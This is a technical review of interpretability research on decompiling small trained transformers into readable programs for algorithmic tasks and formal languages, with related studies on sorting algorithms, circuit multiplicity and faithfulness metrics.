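Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, each on one of 11 algorithmic tasks or 17 formal languages. For every task, they tried 108 combinations of layer count (1, 2 or 4), heads per layer (1, 2 or 4), model dimension (16, 64 or 256), learning rate and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). They kept the model that stayed most accurate on longer inputs and, for some tasks, a few others for comparison. The recovered programs therefore describe the best of many training runs rather than a typical one.

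Training inputs had at most 50 tokens. Training stopped after 30,000 steps, or earlier if a model answered every test input of up to 50 tokens correctly. Decompilation used inputs of up to 150 tokens. A model trained only on positions 1 to 50 would have untrained embeddings for later positions, so Huang and colleagues started the position numbering at random points during training.

| Algorithmic task | Input | Answer |
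|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | o b r o | o |
| Most frequent bit | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Sort | 14 23 6 9 | 6 9 14 23 |
| Count | 14 19 | 14 15 16 17 18 19 |
| Copy, no token repeated | 14 23 6 9 | 14 23 6 9 |
| Copy in reverse, no token repeated | 14 23 6 9 | 9 6 23 14 |
| Copy, no pair of neighbours repeated | 1 2 1 3 | 1 2 1 3 |
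| Copy, two symbols freely repeated | a b a a b | a b a a b |
| Parity | 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 |
| Binary addition | 10 + 11 | 101 |

Each input begins with a start marker and has a separator between the question and the answer. Every answer that can be longer than one token ends with an end marker.

The formal languages include the seven Tomita languages (a standard test set of patterns in 0s and 1s), brackets nested up to 2, 3, 4 or 12 deep, and six other patterns. For these languages, the model reads only valid strings and has to mark, at each position, every symbol that may come next. If the language consists of even-length strings of a's, only another "a" may follow a single "a", but after two a's the string may also end. Huang and colleagues chose this task over classifying strings as valid or invalid because most random invalid strings are easy to spot, which lets models learn shortcuts.

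Decompilation succeeded on eight of the algorithmic tasks (all but the last three in the table) and on nine of the languages. The next table shows how much the main programs shrank. The starting lengths come from the formula for the size of the exact translation.

| Task | Layers × heads | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1 × 4 | 56 | 3 |
| Most frequent letter | 4 × 4 | 16,201,616 | 3 |
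| Copy, no token repeated | 2 × 1 | 132 | 7 |
| Copy, no pair repeated (MLPs left whole) | 2 × 4 | 612 | 9 |
| Sort | 1 × 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Count | 1 × 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Brackets up to 4 deep | 1 × 2 | 32 | 4 |

### The most frequent letter

The shortest of these programs, lightly rewritten, is

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=zeros)
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
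```

The empty brackets in line 1 mean there is no selector, so every position so far gets equal weight. In line 2, `op` applies to ordinary tokens and `special_op` to the markers.

For the input "o b r o", the model has to answer at the separator, after reading six tokens, including the two markers. Line 1 gives "o" a share of 2/6 and every other token a share of 1/6. Line 2 multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and passes the result to that letter's logit, so "o" scores about 3,333 while "b" and "r" score about 1,667. Line 2 does not pass on the markers' shares. If it did, a one-letter input would produce a three-way tie between the letter, the start marker and the separator.

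Even in an input of 150 tokens, a letter that occurs just once more than any other scores about 67 points higher, which gives it practically all the probability.

The method named every operation in this program, so the program can be read without interpreting heatmaps. It recovered the same three lines from the four-layer model, which needed only one of its 16 heads and none of its MLPs. After the naming step, the program agreed with the four-layer model on practically all test inputs, up from 98%.

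The result also held across training runs. Ten one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds gave seven different pruned graphs but the same program. The graphs differed because they record which head performs each operation, a detail the program omits.

This is the mechanism that the theory of C-RASP suggests, with uniform attention doing the counting.

### Copying and induction heads

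The program for copying a string without repeated tokens has two rounds of attention. Here and in the programs below, descriptive names replace the original variable names:

```
1. previous   = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. label      = aggregate(s=previous, v=token)
3. match      = select(q=token, k=label, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==start))
4. fetched    = aggregate(s=match, v=token)
5. copy_score = project(inp=fetched, op=(inp==out), special_op=zeros)
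6. end_score  = project(op=constant)
7. prediction = softmax(copy_score+end_score)
```

Lines 1 and 2 label each position with the token just before it. Lines 3 and 4 look for the position whose label equals the current token and fetch the token there. The table traces the program on the input 14 23 6 9.

| Position | Token | `label` | `fetched` | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | | |
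| 1 | 14 | start | | |
| 2 | 23 | 14 | | |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | | |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | | |
| 5 | separator | 9 | half start, half 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | separator | 23 | 23 |
| 7 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | separator | end |

At position 7, for example, the current token is 23. Position 3 has the label 23 and holds a 6, so the model outputs 6.

The two ends of the copy are special cases. At the separator, the program searches for the label "start" instead of the separator's own label. Positions 0 and 1 both have the label "start", because position 0 can attend only to itself. The program therefore fetches a mixture of the start marker and 14, and line 5 ignores the start marker. At position 9, the token that followed 9 in the original string is the separator, which line 5 also ignores. All the scores from line 5 are then zero, so the constant in line 6 makes the program predict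 the end marker.

Primitives replaced all the matrices in this program, so Huang and colleagues describe it as fully expressed in primitives. The constant in line 6, however, is still a learned vector. Its entries are far smaller than the multiplier of 10,000, so it matters only when nothing else favours a token. Its purpose is clear from its high value for the end marker.

Interpretability researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, a mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it as the way a transformer would copy without repeats, as had Huang, Yang and colleagues. Here the same program was recovered from a trained model's weights without anyone specifying it in advance.

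For copying in reverse, the method recovered what Huang and colleagues call an anti-induction head. After a 6, the model has to output 23, the token before the 6 in the original string. The program searches for the current token much as an induction head does, but returns the token before it instead of the one after it.

### Two programs for the same copying task

If tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot, as in "1 2 1 3", the model has to use the last two tokens to find the next one. Huang and colleagues recovered two different programs for this task from networks with the same size and training settings. They had saved one of the networks at step 3,300.

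One program fetches the two tokens before each position and combines them with the current token in a Cartesian product. With 16 numbers there are 4,096 possible triples, not counting those that contain markers. A selector then compares triples. Suppose the original string contains "1 2 1 3" and the model has copied "1 2 1" so far. The selector finds the position in the original string whose two preceding tokens are 2 and 1, and the program outputs the 3 at that position.

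The library's Cartesian product replaced the original network's first MLP, which had built these triples. A person still had to interpret the table that compares triples and the table that extracts the answer. The head that looks two places back kept a learned matrix, although the library has a primitive for that shift.

The other program uses only `select` and `aggregate`. A head adds up the scores from its selectors, so a position that matches on both tokens can outscore one that matches on only one. The program therefore doesn't need to represent triples. It agreed with its network on 99% of inputs, compared with 91% for the program with triples. Sun and Toneva had shown with hand-built examples that different algorithms can solve the same task with high accuracy, and these two programs confirm this in trained networks.

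### Sorting

The sorting program has one round of attention and one MLP:

```
1. next_larger = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
2. candidates  = aggregate(s=next_larger, v=token)
3. sharpened   = element_wise_op(candidates)
4. scores      = project(inp=sharpened, op=(inp==out))
5. prediction  = softmax(scores)
```

The matrix `A` has a row and a column for each of the 150 numbers and four markers. In each number's row, the highest scores belong to slightly larger numbers, and the scores decrease from there. Each number therefore attends mostly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than itself. The separator attends to the smallest number in the list.

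| Current token | Larger numbers in "10 15 4 9" | Main target of attention | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | – | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | none | end |

Attention is sometimes split among several numbers. In one sample, the three largest shares were 0.63, 0.21 and 0.09. The MLP in line 3 sharpens such a mixture so that the leading number scores well above the others. After the last number, no candidate stands out, which causes the MLP to favour the end marker. In the samples, the end marker scored highest when the start marker had a large share of the attention.

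None of these operations received a name from the library. (The diagonal in line 4 is only the convention for the output of an unnamed MLP.) The account above is based on a person's interpretation of one large heatmap and lists of sample inputs to the MLP. The final program agreed with the model on 90% of inputs, which only just meets the criterion.

The mechanism appears stable. Ten models with different seeds all generalized and gave the same pruned graph. They yielded two programs, and the corresponding matrices had an average correlation of 0.96.

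The program differs from Weiss and colleagues' RASP program, which needs two layers. Their transformers produced the whole sorted list at once, so each position had to determine which number belonged there. A model that writes one number at a time only has to find the number that follows the one it just wrote, which a single head can do. Weiss and colleagues' one-layer models apparently counted symbols instead. How a model outputs its answer can therefore change the algorithm it learns.

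### Counting

For the input "72 75", the model should write 72 73 74 75 and stop. The ten-line program divides this into three jobs.

Most of the counting doesn't use attention. One line of the program projects the current token directly to the logits through a matrix that favours the next number, such as 73 after 72 and 74 after 73.

That matrix cannot determine where the count begins, because the current token at that point is the separator. Instead, one attention head attends from the separator to the smaller of the two given numbers, and another matrix passes 72 to the output. This signal is weaker than the counting signal, so it determines the prediction only at the separator.

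The model also has to detect when to stop. In one head, ordinary numbers attend to larger numbers, which here means the upper limit of 75. A second head does much the same, but also favors large numbers regardless of the current token, and its output goes through an MLP. When the current token is 75, neither head has a larger number to attend to, and the path through the MLP triggers the end marker.

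No part of this program has a name from the library. Huang and colleagues interpreted five learned matrices and vectors from heatmaps, and the MLP from samples. Both heads have imperfect attention patterns, and Huang and colleagues think the heads probably compensate for each other's errors. The MLP visibly sharpens its input when the number in question is 1 or 10, but not when it is 100. They attribute this difference to the second head attending more to large numbers.

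A second counting model, with two layers, divides the work in the same way. One group of lines finds the starting number, another adds one, and a third controls the end marker through a more complicated route.

### Brackets up to four deep

In this language, "a" is an opening bracket and "b" a closing one. At most four brackets may be open at once, and a string may end only when all of them are closed. The program has four lines:

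```
1. shares     = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. allowed    = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores     = project(inp=allowed, op=(inp==out))
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

After "a a b", the model has read four tokens including the start marker. Line 1 gives "a" a share of 0.50 and gives "b" and the start marker 0.25 each. The MLP in line 2 turns these shares into a score for each symbol, and a positive score means the symbol may come next. The table shows the measured scores for this input and three others.

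| String so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start | Score for a | Score for b | Score for end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 32.85 | 10.34 | −12.54 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 270.38 | −95.60 | 246.57 |
| a b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.41 | −32.74 | 79.60 |
| a a a a | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.56 | 6.22 | −9.10 |

One bracket is open after "a a b", so the model allows another opening bracket or a closing one, but does not allow the string to end. After "a b" it forbids a closing bracket, and after "a a a a" it allows only a closing bracket.

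Averaging seems to throw away the information needed for the limit of four, because shares do not reveal how many brackets there are. The start marker solves this problem. It occurs exactly once, so if the model has read $n$ tokens, the marker's share is $1/n$. The condition for another opening bracket is

$$
\frac{\#a}{n}-\frac{\#b}{n}<4\cdot\frac{1}{n}
$$

where $\#a$ and $\#b$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Multiplying by $n$ gives $\#a-\#b<4$, the actual rule. For "a a b" the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 1, so an "a" may follow. For "a a a a" both sides are 0.8, so it may not. The rules for the other symbols need only the two shares: "b" may follow if there are more a's than b's, and the string may end if the shares are equal.

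The method found the uniform average automatically, but no primitive matched the MLP. Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from the signs of the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. The program itself agreed with the model on 99% of inputs.

Bracket counting also matches earlier hypotheses about how transformers process such languages. The recovered program is simpler than the C-RASP program for balanced brackets, which uses a second level of counting to detect a bracket that closed too early. The recovered program has no such check and would treat "b a" like "a b". It is simpler partly because Huang and colleagues set a task in which the model sees only valid strings and has to rule out only invalid next symbols, which makes the check unnecessary.

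Programs for brackets nested up to 2 and up to 12 deep are more complicated versions of the same idea. Their attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, and later operations must account for this.

### Languages that need little or no attention

In some languages, the current token determines which tokens may come next. One such language consists of one or more "a"s, then one or more "b"s, and so on up to "e". Its program is a single table that maps the current token to the permitted next ones, so an "a" may be followed by "a" or "b", and an "e" by another "e" or the end. The language of repeated "10" has a similar program. The program for strings made only of 1s needs no table, just a constant that permits a 1 or the end at every position. These programs matched their models on every test input. The tables are learned matrices without names, but they are small enough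 to read directly.

Other languages require the model to remember one fact about the past. In one, a's and b's come before a single "d", and b's and c's come after it. An attention head puts weight on "d" if it has occurred, and a table maps this to the symbols allowed next. The last Tomita language allows a block of 0s, then a block of 1s, then another block of 0s and another block of 1s. Its program uses two rounds of attention to detect when 1s, then 0s, then more 1s have occurred, and then forbids another 0.

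For the language of strings with an even number of a's, the model uses position. Every token except the start marker is an "a", so the model can determine whether the count is even from the distance to the start. Because positions were numbered randomly during training, the start marker is not always at position 0, and a head first finds its position. An MLP then compares that position with the current one and allows the string to end at every second step. The method labeled the selector that finds the start marker, and a person interpreted the MLP. The program for three interleaved bit strings also uses position in a repeating pattern, which it needs to keep the strings separate.

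## Which models could not be decompiled, and why

Huang and colleagues tried to decompile 48 models, succeeding with 22 and failing with 26. The method mostly worked on models that generalized to longer inputs and failed on those that didn't. They counted a model as generalizing if it reached at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens after training on inputs of at most 50.

### Successes and failures by task

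The table gives accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens for the algorithmic tasks. Where a task had several decompiled models, it gives the highest accuracy among them. The last column leaves out models saved partway through training.

| Task | Decompiled model | Model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 99.7% | – |
| Most frequent bit | 100% | – |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 97.9% | 19.5% |
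| Sort | 100% | – |
| Count | 99.3% | 0% |
| Copy, no token repeated | 99.1% | 0% |
| Copy in reverse, no token repeated | 99.6% | 0% |
| Copy, no pair of neighbours repeated | 99.8% | 0% |
| Copy, two symbols freely repeated | none | 0% |
| Parity | none | 63.2% |
| Binary addition | none | 0% |

Of the 31 models for these tasks, 13 generalized and yielded programs, and the other 18 did neither. Network size does not explain the split. Two counting models each had one layer, four heads and 256 dimensions, and their training settings differed only in the learning rate. The model with the lower rate scored 94.8% on the longest inputs and yielded the ten-line counting program, while the other scored 0% and yielded no program.

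The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 18 failures are unfinished models from just two training runs. Huang and colleagues also chose the comparison models partly so that some tasks would have both a model that generalized and one that did not.

The results for formal languages are more mixed. The best model generalized on 14 of the 17 languages, and the method recovered programs for nine of those. The table lists the remaining eight of the 17.

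| Language | Layers × heads | Up to 50 tokens | 101 to 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3: no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 4 × 4 | 100% | 88.3% |
| Tomita 5: even length and an even number of 1s | 2 × 1 | 98.9% | 21.6% |
| Tomita 6: number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 2 × 2 | 68.1% | 2.3% |
| Tomita 4: never three 0s in a row | 2 × 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets up to 3 deep | 1 × 1 | 100% | 100% |
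| (aaaa)\*: a's in multiples of four | 2 × 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (abab)\*: "abab" repeated | 1 × 1 | 100% | 100% |
| {0,1,2}\*02\*: the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 1 × 1 | 100% | 100% |

### Five models that generalized but gave no program

The last five models in the table answered every test input correctly at every length. They failed because of the linear layer norm assumption: Huang and colleagues could not find constants that replaced the division in layer normalization and still kept match accuracy at 90%. (The model for brackets up to 12 deep also fell slightly short in the first pruning stage, but it passed in a later one, so it counts as a success.)

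At least four of the five languages have short programs. The four-line program for brackets up to 4 deep would work for depth 3 if its limit on open brackets were changed from 4 to 3. A program can rule out three 0s in a row by checking only the two preceding symbols. Strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four need a repeating pattern of positions, much like strings of even length, for which the method did recover a program. The same kind of pattern works for "abab".

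The obstacle therefore lies in the particular networks rather than in the languages. The method decompiled the network for depth 2 but not the one for depth 3, although both had one layer, one head and 16 dimensions. Huang and colleagues kept only one network per language, so another training run might have produced a depth-3 network that the method could decompile.

By contrast, Huang, Yang and colleagues had proved that the fifth language, {0,1,2}\*02\*, has no C-RASP program, and their models had failed to generalize on it. The later model may have scored perfectly because the test was easy. To know whether the string may end, a model has to find the last symbol that is not a 2. If the three symbols are equally likely, the chance that ten given symbols in a row are all 2s is about 1 in 59,000. A model that could look back only ten symbols would therefore get more than 99% of random 150-token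 strings entirely right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike earlier researchers, they did not design hard test strings for this language.

They also acknowledge that the method can miss a short algorithm when layer normalization is not close to linear or when MLPs cannot be split, but describe this as uncommon. That fits the results on algorithmic tasks, where the method recovered a program from every model that generalized. It fits the formal-language results less well, because the method failed on five of the 14 models that generalized.

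### Ten seeds per task

Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test of the pattern. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which some model had generalized, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, and kept all ten.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
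| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, no token repeated | 7 | 7 |
| Copy in reverse, no token repeated | 8 | 9 |
| Copy, no pair of neighbours repeated | 10 | 7 |

Of the 80 models, 56 generalized and 56 yielded programs, but they were not all the same models. On the interleaved strings, two models yielded programs although none generalized. At least one model for copying in reverse also yielded a program without generalizing. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten models generalized but three yielded no program. At least six models therefore met only one of the two criteria, and there could be more, because equal totals do not guarantee that the same models met both.

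In a June 2026 summary, Aleksandra Bakalova, one of Huang's co-authors, writes that models that do not length-generalize cannot be decompiled. The seed experiment shows a strong tendency in that direction, but with exceptions. The method allows such exceptions because a program only has to match the model, including its mistakes. Some of these models may also have narrowly missed the 90% mark for generalization, but Huang and colleagues do not report their exact accuracy.

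The experiment also shows how much some results depend on luck. Only one of the ten counting models generalized, although all ten had the same design and settings as the model that yielded the ten-line program.

### Does failure mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues think that models that do not generalize probably rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures. They therefore treat a failure to extract a program as information about the model, not as a weakness of their method.

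Theory supports this view for parity, addition and copying arbitrary strings, none of which has a C-RASP program. But a C-RASP program has to work at every length, so a model might still follow a short rule that works only up to 50 tokens. D-RASP could express such a rule because, unlike C-RASP, it lets a program refer to individual positions. Theory also cannot explain why some models for counting or for copying without repeats could not be decompiled, since other models learned short programs for the same tasks.

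Some of the models that could not be decompiled had not learned their task. At training lengths, the addition model got 50% of its answers right and the Tomita 6 model got 68.1%. Failing to decompile them shows little about whether a model that had learned the task would have a readable mechanism.

The method also usually rejects a model before the search for a short program begins, because the constants that replace layer normalization have to work first. Huang and colleagues gave up on a model only after trying negative penalties, which reward keeping edges. A model can therefore fail with most of its graph intact. Such a failure indicates that the model needs its normalization to respond to the input, but that response could be one step of a short algorithm.

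Huang and colleagues tested whether normalization was the only obstacle by pruning again every model that had failed this step, this time with its original layer normalization. Most still needed a large share of their edges to reach 90% match accuracy. This suggests that they had no simple mechanism, since models of similar size that generalized could usually lose most of their edges. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because of the inputs on which the pruned models had to match the originals.

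On most tasks, the test lengths were spread evenly up to 150 tokens, so about two-thirds of the inputs were longer than any in training. A model that does not generalize gives many wrong answers on these inputs, and the pruned model has to reproduce those answers. A program that matched the model perfectly up to 50 tokens and never matched it beyond that would score only about 33%. The extra edges may therefore be needed to imitate erratic mistakes rather than to do the task.

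Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, five scored 0% and the other scored 50.8%. This time, they required the pruned models to match the originals only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three now passed the first stage, but the other three still had match accuracies near zero.

The three successes show that these models behave more simply at training lengths, which the requirement to match long inputs had obscured. They cannot explain why the models fail on longer inputs, because normalization starts to matter there and the simplified versions stop agreeing with the originals. The three failures are better evidence for Huang and colleagues' view, since these models were nearly perfect on the inputs in question. But this experiment again replaced layer normalization with constants. Huang and colleagues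 did not report a test that kept the original normalization and used only short inputs, which could show whether the three models have complicated mechanisms or just need normalization to work.

### Models saved during training

Huang and colleagues also tried to follow how a program develops during training. They saved copies of two models whenever accuracy in one of three length ranges had risen by more than 25 percentage points since the last saved copy. The table gives the results for copying without repeated tokens.

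| Training step | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens | 101 to 150 tokens | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | no |
| 1,200 | 92.5% | 44.2% | 0.4% | no |
| 1,300 | 99.4% | 93.7% | 50.8% | no |
| 1,400 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 81.0% | no |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | yes |

Copying without repeated pairs showed the same pattern. At step 2,200, the model scored 99.2% at training lengths and 74.2% on the longest inputs, and the method recovered no program from it. At step 3,300, the scores were 100% and 99.8%, and the method decompiled the model.

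These results fit the link between generalization and decompilation, but they do not show that a short program appeared suddenly at the end. At step 1,400, the copying model was already right on 99.2% of inputs up to twice its training length, so the induction mechanism found in the final model was probably mostly in place by then, but still depended on layer normalization or worked alongside leftovers from earlier in training. Huang and colleagues conclude only that normalization played an important role in these two models until they reached perfect accuracy at training lengths.

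### Two ways to sort

The failed models show that training can produce different solutions to one task, but they don't show how those solutions work. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) analysed such a case in detail in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of exactly 16 different numbers. All the models they compared sorted these lists perfectly, but each had learned one of two algorithms, depending on its random starting weights.

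Gatmiry and colleagues told the algorithms apart by removing the second layer's attention. This made no difference in "single-stage" models but reduced accuracy to about zero in "two-stage" models. Only the two-stage models, which used more of the network, could sort much longer lists, up to the whole vocabulary.

In a single-stage model, each number attends mainly to the next larger number in the list, but also to several others above it. The MLPs then apparently pick the right one from this mixture. The method works when the numbers are well spread out and fails when they are close together. For a list of $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is

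$$
\frac{N+1}{K+1}
$$

The average gap between numbers in a list drawn from 1 to 256 is about 15 for 16 numbers, about 2 for 128, and exactly 1 for all 256. Longer lists therefore consist mostly of closely spaced numbers, which were rare in the training data of single-stage models. These models fail even on a list of 16 consecutive numbers, so length itself does not cause the failures.

In two-stage models, the first layer can often handle small gaps by itself, and the second takes over as the gaps grow. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number. Redirecting the second layer changed the answer to that number almost every time, regardless of the gap. Redirecting the first layer while keeping the second layer's attention unchanged worked only for small gaps.

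For gaps of ordinary size, the first layer also seems to give the second a rough upper limit, so the second layer only has to search between the current number and that limit. At average gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

Small changes in the starting weights determined which algorithm a model learned. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26% of models became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero.

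These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose sorting models had one layer and one head. Their models generalized and could be decompiled into programs for all ten seeds. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained models with one layer and one head, but theirs failed on long lists. The difference must therefore come from something other than the number of layers and heads.

| | Huang and colleagues | Gatmiry and colleagues |
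|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a training list | varied, up to about 50 | always 16 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 150 | 256 |
| Chance that the next whole number is also in the list | up to about 33% | about 6% |
| Position embeddings | yes, with random starting points | none |
| Model dimension | 256 | 64 |
| One-layer, one-head models on long lists | succeeded | failed |

The range of training lists is the most likely explanation. In a list of 50 numbers between 1 and 150, a number's immediate successor is present about a third of the time, so the training data included many gaps of 1. Shorter lists provided examples of large gaps.

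Gatmiry and colleagues found that training on lists of a single fixed length does not prepare a model for both runs of consecutive numbers and large gaps. Their two-layer, single-stage models scored 89% on a run of consecutive numbers after training on lists of 32, and 100% after training on lists of 64. But models trained on longer lists could not handle gaps as large. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' condition that training data must be varied enough to rule out solutions that work only on part of the task. However, nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the mix of list lengths, and the models also differed in width and in their use of positions.

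Huang and colleagues' sorting models generalized to longer inputs even though they had position embeddings, probably because the random starting points trained every embedding and the recovered program does not use position. Gatmiry and colleagues left out position embeddings because they considered this necessary for handling longer inputs.

Extra heads also helped. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, even single-stage models generalized, and so did one-layer models. Sorting long lists therefore requires some way of separating numbers that are close together, but not a second layer. One-layer models with a single head did not learn to separate them when trained on lists of 16 numbers.

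The study casts some doubt on the idea that simpler solutions generalize, but it does not refute the conjecture about short programs. A model that uses fewer layers does not necessarily run a shorter program, because an MLP that separates a mixture of numbers may need many special cases. Gatmiry and colleagues did not translate either algorithm into code, so it is unknown whether only the two-stage models would decompile.

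Among models trained to find only the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed and the single-stage models generalized better. The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists but common in long ones. The single-stage models were worse at handling repeated numbers, but this did less harm on longer lists. In both tasks, the solution that generalized better was the one whose weak points did not become more common as the lists grew.

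## Whether the pruned graph is the model's own mechanism

Match accuracy compares a program with a model only by their outputs. Most of the models that Huang and colleagues decompiled answer nearly every input correctly, so any other correct program for the same task would match them about equally well. The main reason to think a recovered program describes its model is that it comes from pruning the model's own computation, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well pruning finds the mechanism the model uses.

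*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) builds two small programs that no output test can tell apart. Both mark each place where a "b" directly follows an "a". One fetches the previous token and tests the two tokens together. The other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. After compilation with Tracr, the two agreed at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters.

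Interventions can show whether a pruned graph is the model's own mechanism. Lžičař ablated the programs' intermediate variables one at a time, then tested whether small changes along different pairs of directions in the residual stream could reproduce the effect on the logits. The pair that the compiler had assigned to the variable reproduced it almost perfectly. Pairs belonging to other named variables left a relative error of at least 0.67, where 0 is a perfect fit, while the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. At the last step of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair, so the test works only on intermediate steps. It also relied on the compiler's record of where each variable is stored, which trained models lack.

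### Many circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for this ambiguity within a single trained model. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that can choose the right name in indirect object identification while every other edge carries zero. Their search trains a mask for each edge, as Edge Pruning does. Once it had found a circuit $R$, they ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing that circuit's edges:

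$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)
$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search favours keeping edge $e$.

This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

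Twenty runs without the penalty, each from a different random start, also produced different circuits. The circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. The shared edges were not an indispensable core either. Three edges forming a single path gave 86.7% accuracy on their own, yet removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

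Chen and colleagues attribute these results to the way contributions add up in the residual stream. Suppose the model outputs the right name once that name's score leads by 1, and 20 edges each add 0.2 to that lead. Any five edges are then enough, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five. Real contributions are unequal, but in a large network many different subsets still have nearly the same total.

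They conclude that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist, because they tested each circuit with the rest of the model silenced. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit therefore either depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first or works only when other parts of the model are silenced. The latter would fit Drori's finding that circuits pruned from weight-sparse models can solve a task differently from the full model.

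How much circuits vary also depends on the loss used to find them. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with a loss that rewarded only the right name, and the least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the loss instead compared the circuit's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the full model's, the minimum overlap rose to 34%. Huang and colleagues use the second kind of loss, so their graphs should vary less than the most striking GPT-2 results suggest.

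### Scores that depend on the measurement

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that a circuit's score can change considerably with details of the ablation. They list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
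- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of ablation choices. For example, "Interpretability in the Wild" describes GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, which was found by hand, as a set of edges but tests it by ablating whole nodes. This leaves every edge between the remaining nodes in place, including edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, so a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the test.

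Comparisons between circuits have the same weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections, and the lists had an average overlap of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the network, which favoured the same heads in both models. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

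The two models were trained separately, so they may really have worked differently. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 that random selections of the same size gave at 75% sparsity. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend that researchers report their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with any overlap.

The circuits still contained causal information. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the nodes found in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in those for single rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%.

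### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit can also mislead when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a standard search does not reveal this. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits for two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

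| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
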